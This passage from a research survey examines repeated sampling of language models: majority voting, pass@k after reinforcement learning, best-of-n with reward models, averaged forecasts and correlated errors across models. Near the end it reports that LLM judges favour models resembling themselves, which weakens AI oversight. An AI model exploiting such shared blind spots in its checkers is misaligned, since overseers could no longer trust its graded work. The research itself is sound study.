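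Samples may agree on a multiple-choice answer partly because of its position in the list. Althoubi describes an audit by Ding (2026) in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that position had contributed to the agreement. The 48% is a rough figure because the samples came from runs that students had submitted separately, without a record of the exact model version.

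Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of such wrong agreement in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model gives each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and compared the agreement with that in a held-back run. For five recent open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, a math competition. Samples can therefore be unanimously wrong without any hidden link between them if the model has a stable preference for one wrong answer.

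For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. These figures came from Ding's data, and differences between the runs may explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues let the model's preferences vary from run to run, the simulation more than closed the gap. They can't tell whether the stable preferences come from pretraining or from tuning.

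Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight model configurations and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. Bahuguna's measurements of Qwen2.5 suggest that this is because the model's reasoning determines the answer before the model writes its letter. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next-best one.

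Agreement among samples can still reduce the number needed. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, stops if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise goes on to a vote of 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the full vote's, and it used 63% of the samples for Qwen2.5 and 71% for Llama 3.

### Committees of one model

Some developers try to create disagreement by prompting copies of one model to play different roles, such as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, tested this trio with Qwen2.5-14B on 100 GSM8K problems and compared embeddings of the first 128 tokens of their reasoning. The average cosine similarity was 0.888, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. On harder problems from MATH-500, it was about 0.90.

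Patel also reports an "effective rank" of 2.17 out of 3 and interprets it as roughly two independent lines of reasoning. This isn't separate evidence, because a pairwise similarity of 0.888 among three texts mathematically implies an effective rank of about 2.2. Three solutions to the same problem would also be fairly similar whoever wrote them, since they share a topic and numbers. Patel's similarity figures don't include a comparison with three samples from a single prompt, which would show how much variety the roles add.

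The accuracy results don't clearly favor the committee. In one run, a version of it in which members saw each other's reasoning, and unusual members had more weight, scored 87%, against 84% for an ordinary vote of five. In a repeat, both scored 85%. A role prompt can change the result of a large vote only if it changes which answer is most common. If all three roles lead the model to the same misconception, their agreement adds no support for the answer.

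### Which predictions held

The accuracy results best fit the view that tuning mostly removes error. If that view is right, one answer from a tuned model should match or beat a pool of base-model answers. It did on all three sets of math problems but not on CRUXEval, where odd scores make the result hard to interpret.

If tuning removes useful variety, voting should help tuned models less, even at equal accuracy. With the base model's own result included, the algebra comparison no longer seems to confirm this, and the geometry results point the other way. The drop of about three points after DPO on CRUXEval supports the prediction, but only on one task.

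If shared mistakes come from something other than preference tuning, wrong majorities should also appear in models without it. The base model's losses on TruthfulQA fit that prediction. A stricter test would check whether base and tuned models favor the same wrong answer on each question, since models with similar accuracy could make different mistakes.

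## Best-of-n and repeated attempts with tuned models

Best-of-n depends on the checker as much as on the model. With a reliable checker, such as a test suite, success depends only on *coverage*, the share of problems on which at least one sample is right. A learned reward model can select rare answers that are bad but score well, so losing rare answers may help when one is used as the checker.

### Measuring coverage

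Researchers measure coverage with pass@k. The formula given earlier needs each problem's true chance of a correct sample, which nobody knows, so they estimate pass@k from n samples of which c are correct. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, give the usual estimator:

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k),

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct sample. With ten samples, two of them correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate straight into the earlier formula gives 67%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. The estimator has no such bias for any k up to n, though it becomes noisy as k approaches n.

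Pass@k on a math test is scored with an answer key, which nobody has for a new problem. It is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy that selecting one of the k attempts could achieve.

### A lead that disappears with more attempts

The dispute over coverage began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the starting models caught up and moved ahead with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

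With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such problems, and it solved 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The trained model also had 25, and it did so for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain the base model's coverage.

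Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on 120 AIME problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly with verifiable rewards, then drew 512 samples per problem from the base model and the trained one. The table gives pass@k in percent, with a hybrid of the two models in the last column.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
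| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model led by 8.4 to 9.5 points up to 64 attempts and by 4.6 points at 128. The lead was gone at 256 attempts, where the trained model scored 61.40% and the base model 61.64%. For someone who can run 16 attempts, the trained model is clearly the better choice.

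Comparing the models at equal numbers of attempts favors the trained model, though, because its answers averaged about 6,500 tokens and the base model's about 3,250. The computation needed for 64 trained-model attempts would cover roughly 128 base-model attempts, and the results at those counts are nearly equal (51.9% and 52.5%, respectively). The base model therefore catches up much sooner when the two are compared at equal computation.

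At each step, the hybrid compares the two models' most probable next tokens. Where they differ, at about 4% of positions, it uses the trained model's token. Everywhere else it samples from the base model. The hybrid kept about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy, and at 256 attempts it solved 6.1 points more problems than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was about as large but less certain, since the interval for that lead just includes zero.

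Mixing whole answers did not work as well. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues used the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest, single-answer accuracy matched the hybrid's, but coverage at 256 attempts was only 61.45%. Changing the trained model's temperature did not bring coverage up to the hybrid's level either. The hybrid runs both models for every token, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for practical use. Its results suggest that much of the accuracy gain comes from a small number of choices, and that a model can make those choices without losing as much coverage.

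### How well the crossover holds up

Two pass@k curves crossing on a graph doesn't establish that the lead has changed hands, even with separate error bars at each k, because estimates at neighboring values of k reuse the same samples. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) develops a stricter test. The trained model must be significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for testing many values of k at once.

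Only one of nine publicly released models passed the test at ordinary limits on answer length. It passed narrowly, and no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. The pair of curves visibly crossed for each of those four, but three of them failed the test.

The test often lacked the data to find a crossover, so failing it is not strong evidence against one. For a model called ProRL, with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem, the test had only about a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the estimated size.

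Limits on answer length can also hide a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%. Each unfinished answer counted as wrong, and the curves did not cross. When the limit was raised to 32,000 tokens, the curves crossed and the result passed the test.

Chen Yang then ran a cleaner comparison at that longer limit, using 1,060 competition problems chosen to avoid overlap with training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8 and 11 points at one attempt but lost about 2 points at 128 attempts. One of them was ProRL, whose developers had reported that long training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss. The crossover therefore occurs in some models, but it is smaller and less general than it appeared in the early graphs.

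The loss comes from a small group of problems. The base model behind ProRL solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Average accuracy on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, while coverage at 128 attempts fell from two problems to one. Across the competition problems, training helped most of the hard ones, but on 2% to 3% of those the base model could solve, the trained model converged on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Starting the trained model from as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution usually didn't help. Majority voting fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, but on these problems even a perfect checker fails, because it has no correct answer to select.

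*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) examined whether training lets a model solve new problems by comparing 20 trained models with their starting points, which already reasoned at length. Under a tight length limit, most of the change in accuracy came from whether the model finished its answer within it. With enough room, the trained models were mainly more reliable on problems the starting models could already solve. Problems the starting model got wrong in all eight tries contributed at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Shan Yang drew more samples or read the solutions. This supports the view that training mostly improves reliability, although eight tries are too few to show whether coverage shrinks at large k.

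Other results show that a crossover isn't inevitable:

- *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a model with 27 billion parameters that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning it stayed ahead of its fine-tuned starting model at every k up to 256, where it solved 96.3% of problems against 85.7%. It alone solved 33 of them, and the starting model alone solved one.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the order of training matters. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Applied directly to the same pretrained model, it raised both.
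- On factual questions, Yang, Zang and colleagues found a clear lead for the trained models up to 64 attempts, which narrowed towards 256.

Supervised fine-tuning can also widen coverage. In Chen Yang's controlled runs, four versions of a small Qwen math model trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning was ahead throughout. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Fine-tuning can therefore make answers more alike, as it did in the Olmo 3 models, and still teach a model to solve more problems.

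### The missing test of preference tuning

All of these results concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so they are weak evidence about preference tuning, which rewards some correct answers more than others. None of the studies above measures pass@k on one model just before and just after DPO or RLHF, which would be the right test.

The closest evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, whose final Think and Instruct models had both been trained with DPO. On GSM8K, all their models, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Post-training had removed more than half of the semantic diversity on this task with almost no loss of coverage. But these problems are easy, and scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear.

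Karouzos and colleagues found that Think scored higher than Instruct on the HumanEval programming problems with one sample (87.7% against 81.2%), but lower with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). They attribute this to Think's extra samples repeating the same solutions.

That explanation is doubtful. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference at 16 attempts is only four problems, and some of the problems overlap with the training data. Across the tasks with checkable answers, Think's correct answers were also more varied than Instruct's, the opposite of what the explanation implies. Because both models had DPO, the comparison can't show what DPO did to either.

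*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured pass@k under preference tuning by comparing standard DPO with a version that has a separate control over variety. On GSM8K, setting the control for less variety generally improved pass@k. For most values of k, standard DPO did best at a temperature of 0.5, below the 1.0 used in training. Both results suggest that much of the remaining variety on these problems was error. On HumanEval, the two versions had almost the same pass@k when k was large. The comparison is between two kinds of DPO, so it doesn't show whether either lowered pass@k relative to the model before preference tuning.

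### Coverage is not variety

Studies of post-training often treat pass@k at large k as a measure of how much variety a model has kept. Rath and colleagues object that pass@k depends only on the chance that a sample is correct. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its samples has the same pass@k whether those solutions use one method or ten.

They tested how much this matters by training a small Qwen model on grade-school math, once using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and once by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different final answers per problem by 1.3 on average, while fine-tuning raised it by about 0.6. The wording of correct solutions was also about 15% less varied after reinforcement learning. Yet pass@32 was 96.9% after reinforcement learning and 97.2% after fine-tuning, a difference well within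 the margin of error.

This agreement is partly due to the problems being easy, but on harder problems from MATH-500 the two methods were also statistically indistinguishable with four or more attempts. On these problems, the starting model had the highest pass@k at every number of attempts. The fine-tuned versions were 3 to 3.5 points below it at up to four attempts, although their answers to the grade-school problems had become more varied. The model trained by reinforcement learning was never significantly below the starting model.

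For best-of-n with a reliable checker, pass@k measures exactly what the user needs. Variety is not a reliable predictor of best-of-n performance, because a model can lose variety without losing coverage, and can lose coverage even as its variety grows. Pass@k becomes a poor guide when someone wants several different correct solutions, for example to choose the simplest program.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

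When a learned reward model picks the answer, the language model has to produce a good one and the reward model has to recognize it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how the result depends on both models. They measure *regret*, which is the average true quality of an ideal target model's answers minus that of the chosen answer.

Their *coverage coefficient* measures how rare the target's answers are among the language model's samples. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the language model, averaged over the target's answers. If the language model is right in 4% of samples, and the target gives only those correct answers in the same proportions, each is 25 times as probable under the target and the coefficient is 25. In this simple case the coefficient is one divided by the chance of a correct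 sample, so pass@k carries the same information. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@k at large k as a practical measure of a related notion of coverage, since the ideal distribution is generally unknown.

The scorer's error, ε², is the average squared gap between its scores and the true quality of the language model's samples. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there are cases in which

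regret ≥ ¼ × √(coverage coefficient × ε²).

With a coefficient of 25 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.025 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If training cut the share of correct samples from 4% to 0.04% and left the scorer's error unchanged, the coefficient would rise to 2,500 and the bound to 0.25, and no method of choosing among the samples could guarantee a smaller loss.

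Best-of-n has a further problem. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, its regret is at most about

coverage coefficient / n + ε × √n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because choosing the highest-scoring of n answers can make a particular answer up to n times as likely as it was in a single draw. If the scorer badly overrates an answer that turns up once in 10,000 samples, the scorer's average error hardly changes, but that answer will probably appear in a pool of 10,000 and be chosen.

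The best n balances the two terms, and it rises as coverage gets worse. If the coefficient grows a hundredfold, the best n grows about 22-fold and the bound on regret nearly fivefold. With poor coverage, the user therefore needs more samples, and each extra sample is another chance for the scorer to overrate a bad answer.

Experiments confirmed that best-of-n can be less accurate than taking a single sample. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small tuned model from Microsoft, answer GSM8K math problems, and used each of four reward models to choose among 8,192 samples. Compared with a single sample, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the smallest reward model and 13.1% higher with the largest.

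A later paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), is more favorable to best-of-n. Sriraman and Block point out that reward models learn from comparisons, so their exact scores mean little. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer wins. Instead of squared error, they measure how often the reward model ranks two ordinary samples wrongly. They judge the result by its win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than an ordinary sample. By this standard, if the user picks the right n, no other method can guarantee a result that beats best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. One reason the conclusions differ is that a rare, extremely good answer can raise average quality a lot but hardly changes a win rate.

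Too large an n is still harmful by this standard. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from a fixed top share of the samples instead of always taking the top scorer. With 10,000 samples and a share of 1%, the user gets one of the 100 highest-scoring answers. Drawing more samples then no longer increases the exposure to freak answers, though someone still has to choose the share.

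### Fewer good candidates, fewer freaks

Narrowing a model's answers can hurt best-of-n by making good answers rarer, but it can also help by making bad answers that the scorer overrates rarer. The balance depends on n, as an invented example shows. Suppose 94.9% of samples give an ordinary wrong answer, 5% give a good answer that the scorer ranks above the ordinary one, and 0.1% give an overrated bad answer that it ranks above both. Best-of-n then succeeds if the n samples include a good answer and no overrated one. The table compares this model with a version sharpened by squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1.

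| Samples | Success, original model | Success, sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 3% |
| 100 | 90% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 94% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% | 99% |

Sharpening makes good answers about 18 times rarer and freaks about 900 times rarer. With 10 or 100 samples, the loss of good answers matters more, and the original model does far better. A pool of 1,000 samples from the original model contains a freak about 63% of the time, and a pool of 8,192 almost always does, so the sharpened model does much better at both sizes. Choosing at random from the top 1% would largely fix the original model's problem, since about 90 of the top 100 answers in a pool of 10,000 would be good.

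The example assumes that freak answers are rarer than good ones and that sharpening does not depend on the scorer. The second assumption fails if the same reward model guides the preference tuning and later picks the best answer, because tuning then makes freaks rarer if the reward model scores them low and more common if it scores them high. At β = 0.1, the RLHF formula makes an answer that the reward model overrates by one point about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rest. If all other answers score the same, a freak that began at 0.1% of samples would make up 96% of them at the theoretical optimum. Real training may stop well short of that, but it pushes in the same direction.

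The net effect of preference tuning on best-of-n with a learned scorer is an open question, because neither Huang and colleagues nor Sriraman and Block compared a model before and after tuning. A developer who wants fewer freak outputs has good reason to select with a different reward model from the one used in training, ideally one that makes different mistakes.

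## Averaging repeated forecasts from one model

Averaging needs no checker and can't worsen the expected Brier score. As derived earlier, the mean of N independent runs has an expected score of A + B/N. B is the sampling noise in one run, and A is what averaging can't remove, which is the error all runs share plus the randomness of the outcome. Two forecasting systems built on tuned models still gain from averaging, but A is far larger than B in both. It is harder to say how much of A comes from preference tuning.

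### Ten runs of GPT-5.1

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of yes/no questions about future events. The test used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from public datasets, such as economic statistics and share prices, and gave the two groups equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 searched the web before each forecast, with filters to exclude prediction markets and anything published after the question's release. Taking the mean of ten runs per question, instead of using one run, improved the score by 6.6%, from 0.1517 to 0.1417 (lower is better).

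These two scores are enough to estimate both parts of the error:

A + B = 0.1517

A + B/10 = 0.1417.

Subtracting gives 0.9 × B = 0.0100, so B is about 0.011 and A about 0.1406. Averaging ten runs leaves a tenth of the noise, so ten runs capture 90% of the possible gain from repetition for any model. A is more informative because it is the score that would remain even with unlimited runs, about 93% of the single-run score.

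A value of 0.011 for B means a run typically lands about 11 percentage points from the model's long-run average on that question. The estimate is rough because the single-run score comes from the first of the ten runs, which may have been better or worse than usual.

The Brier score can't show how much of A is luck, but logical contradictions can reveal shared error without using outcomes. For many of the questions, Yuan and colleagues added alternatives so that exactly one event on the list had to happen, and the probabilities should therefore sum to one. The squared gap between the sum and one averaged 0.224 for single runs and 0.176 for ten-run means. The same fit puts the limit for unlimited runs at 0.171, so even without sampling noise the sum would typically differ from one by about 0.41.

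Averaging worked much better on pairs of an event and its opposite. It reduced the squared gap from 0.047 to 0.011, and about 85% of the single-run figure was noise, according to the fit.

Yuan and colleagues also beat the fitted limit on averaging by fine-tuning a smaller model on resolved questions. The smaller model read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions, then corrected the forecasts. It scored 0.1375, below the limit of 0.1406, although its lead over the ten-run mean could be due to chance (p = 0.21). When it saw only the probabilities, its improvement over a single run shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A version that read ten runs on the same question, without related questions, improved by 8.9%. The reasoning in repeated runs therefore seems to contain useful information that averaging the final numbers loses.

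### The AIA Forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater built a system that runs OpenAI's o3 model, with web search, ten times per question. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested it on 498 earlier ForecastBench questions. A single run scored 0.1182, the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, and the median scored about the same as the mean, at 0.1138. The next table shows the same fit for both systems.

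| System | One run | Mean of ten | Limit for unlimited runs | Share of single-run score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with search | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 0.1406 | 93% |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.1135 | 96% |

The question sets differ, so the table doesn't show which system forecasts better. The AIA Forecaster's runs were closer together, about 7 points from their long-run average, and averaging them improved its forecasts less.

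Alur and colleagues also measured how the score changes with the number of runs. They collected 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from them. The score improved sharply between one and five runs and only modestly from five to fifteen. This matches the formula, under which averaging five runs removes 80% of the noise and averaging fifteen removes 93%. With one run per question, the score for the whole set also varied considerably between draws, so comparing two forecasters on single runs can make the worse one look better.

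To improve on the mean, Alur and colleagues added a supervisor agent, a language model that reads all ten forecasts, identifies where they disagree, and searches for facts that could settle the disagreement, such as how often similar events have happened. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise keeps the mean. This system scored 0.1125. A supervisor that reconciled the forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, and Alur and colleagues found that such supervisors gave outliers too much weight. A supervisor that had to choose one of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191.

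The size of the supervisor's advantage over the plain mean is uncertain. For a single run on the same questions, the report gives a score of 0.1182 in its table on averaging and 0.1199 in its table on supervisors, which doesn't include the plain mean. The difference of 0.0017 may only reflect which runs Alur and colleagues drew, but it is slightly larger than the supervisor's 0.0015 lead over the mean.

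### Why the runs differ

When a model only writes text, its runs differ because of random word choice. If the model can also search, a small difference in wording can grow. On a question about interest rates, one run may search for the latest inflation figures and another for a speech by the head of the central bank. They then read different articles, which lead to different follow-up searches, so the two forecasts rest on different evidence. Alur and colleagues list several causes of instability, including missed facts, reliance on the wrong base rate and occasional random outliers.

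The formula therefore treats real differences in information as noise. Averaging pools this information crudely, because it gives every run the same weight. If nine runs miss an official announcement and forecast 30%, while one finds it and forecasts 95%, the mean is only 36.5%. A supervisor that checks the announcement can do much better, which may be why reading the reasoning helped in both systems.

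Better evidence can also improve forecasts more than averaging repeated runs does. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster's score improved from 0.1230 without search to 0.1140 with its best search method, about twice the gain from averaging ten runs.

Leaked information may account for some of the variety between runs in such tests. Search engines sometimes return pages updated after the supposed forecast date, so the outcome may leak into some runs and not others. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. Excluding every response their detector flagged changed the score by only 0.2%, so leaks probably explain little of the result.

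Training can change how much evidence a run collects. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 2,100 resolved prediction-market questions, with the Brier score as the reward, and let the model run its own searches. Average search attempts per run fell from 3.8 to 2.25. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

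Despite the improvement, the trained model's overall score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. The calibration figures are also not directly comparable, because the untrained model gave a forecast on only 79% of questions and the trained one on nearly all of them. Afifi and colleagues did not test whether runs on the same question became more alike, which would make repetition less useful.

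### Training on outcomes

No published study appears to run a base model and its preference-tuned version through the same event-forecasting pipeline. Doing so would be awkward because base models don't reliably follow instructions or return answers in a fixed format. The closest substitute compares a tuned model before and after further training on real outcomes.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI had already post-trained. They trained copies of it on 7,076 resolved questions, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. They then drew five forecasts from each copy for each of 965 new questions. Every forecast for a question used the same news summaries, so a copy's five forecasts differed only through random word choice.

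| Model | One run, on average | Median of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on outcomes | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 0.0073 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 0.0038 |
| Trained on the logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 0.0026 |

Training cut the gain from repeated runs by about half or more, and the results were similar under the study's three other scoring rules. Yet a single run from either trained model in the table was much better than the median of five runs from the original model.

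The formula also shows roughly which part of the error fell, although it is exact for means and these figures are medians. Before training, A was about 0.177 and B about 0.009. Training on the Brier score reduced A to about 0.160, which accounts for roughly 80% of the improvement in a single run. With training on the logarithmic score, the fall in A accounts for about 72%. Most of the benefit therefore came from reducing error that more runs would not have removed.

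Turtel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model that divides forecast error into bias, lack of information and noise. They define noise as any variation in forecasts unrelated to outcomes, which includes more than variation between runs. For the model trained on the Brier score, less bias reduced error by 5.8% of the untrained model's score, better information by 3.7% and less noise by 0.4%. For the model trained on the logarithmic score, the reductions were 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6%.

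Before training, the runs typically differed from their average by nearly 10 points, about as much as GPT-5.1's runs did with search. Random word choice alone can apparently make a tuned model's forecasts vary widely.

These results don't show that preference tuning would help in the same way. The reward here was accuracy on real events, so training directly penalized shared error. Preference tuning relies on raters, who usually can't know whether a forecast will turn out to be good.

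### Forecasts that are too cautious

Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge their forecasts too much, for example by answering 60% when 85% would be right, and they consider RLHF the likely cause. If every run hedges, averaging more runs won't correct the forecast, and ten runs that all answer 60% can seem reliable because they agree.

Their correction, a form of Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds of each averaged forecast by √3. This raises a forecast of 80% to about 92% and lowers one of 20% to about 8%. The correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. The complete system, which combines the correction with the supervisor, had a score statistically indistinguishable from that of human superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests.

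The evidence that RLHF causes the hedging is weak, because Alur and colleagues did not test a base model. Not all tuned models hedge, either. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score worsened by 1.7%.

### Forecasting growth that later breaks

Simulated epidemics provide more direct evidence that post-training can add errors that repetition doesn't cancel. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared the base and instruct (tuned) versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model received the first 60 case counts from each of 100 growing epidemics, as numbers without explanation, and continued each series ten times. In every simulation, a public health intervention later made cases peak and decline.

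The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes/no events to quantities. Lower is better. It can be written as

CRPS = average distance from a sample to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two samples.

Suppose the outcome is 100 cases, and half of a model's samples are 100 while the other half are 1,000. The average distance to the outcome is 450, and so is the average distance between samples. The CRPS is the first distance minus half the second, or 225. If training removes the correct forecasts, so that every sample is 1,000, the CRPS worsens to 900.

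The table gives the results 210 steps ahead.

| Model size | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, instruct | Epidemics where the instruct score was at least ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Post-training hardly changed the smaller model's median error but made many of its forecasts far worse. The larger model's median error rose to about 34 times its base version's. The problem grew with the forecasting horizon. At 16 steps, error did not increase tenfold on any epidemic at either size, but at 90 steps it did on 27% of epidemics for the smaller model and 51% for the larger. On series with steady linear growth, the larger base and instruct models did equally well at 210 steps, while the smaller instruct model's median error was about 21% higher than its base version's.

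These scores use all ten samples, so repetition did not cancel the error. They can't show how much of the damage came from every sample following the growth trend too far and how much came from losing the lower samples that would have offset the overshoot.

The comparison covers all of Llama's post-training, including instruction tuning, RLHF and safety training. Merrill and colleagues point out that Meta has not released the intermediate models, so the result can't be attributed to preference tuning alone. The test also gave the instruct models bare numbers instead of the chat format they were trained on. This may have hurt their forecasts somewhat, but their good results at short horizons and on linear series suggest that the format was not the main problem. Merrill and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gruver and colleagues in which Llama 2 chat models forecast time series worse than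 their base versions.

A model may make this error even when its output acknowledges that a trend can break. In another of the study's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. Its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and the median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

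It is unclear whether post-training does similar harm on the yes/no questions that most forecasting systems answer. Merrill and colleagues tested 28 tuned models on forecasts about a simulated strategy game. More capable models had worse CRPS at the longest horizon (a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy) but better Brier scores on yes/no questions about the same game worlds (a correlation of +0.45). A yes/no question covers only whether a quantity will pass a threshold, so a forecast that is a million times too high is penalized no more than one that is slightly too high.

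## Whether different models make different errors

Averaging more runs of one model doesn't remove its bias, so the usual advice is to pool models from several developers. This helps only if the models err on different questions or in different directions. Even when their errors are unrelated, pooling a strong model with a weak one can give worse answers than using the strong model alone.

### How often two wrong models agree

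Kim and colleagues found the 60% agreement between wrong models using 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. They also analyzed 349 models on 12,032 harder questions, most of which had ten options. When two models both got one of these harder questions wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Accuracy affected agreement between models more than sharing a developer did. On the four-option test, the regression implies about 74% agreement between two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% between two that are each one standard deviation less accurate. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on that test and 7 on the other. Someone who pools the best model from each company is therefore choosing the models most likely to share mistakes.

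"Chance" here means that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, but some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all errors, and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two unrelated models would then pick the same wrong option on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both got wrong, almost exactly what Kim and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, because strong models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing a mistake.

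A tempting wrong answer wins the vote whether the models learned the same misconception from shared text or the question writer made that answer convincing. The cause matters only for deciding whether common training explains the shared error.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the overlap in errors comes from some questions being harder than others. Using data from the same two leaderboards, they fitted a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct response depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They then checked whether language models succeeded and failed together more often than the statistical model predicts. Measured this way, most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

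This doesn't rule out shared blind spots, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that, with enough hidden factors, any pattern of agreement can look like independence. They can't tell whether the leaderboard models share few errors or share so many that the method can't detect them.

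Shared mistakes also make it less useful to have one company's model check another's, which people often do in best-of-n when there is no test suite. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because shared mistakes were counted as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine judge models graded free-text answers and gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65).

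### Votes across developers

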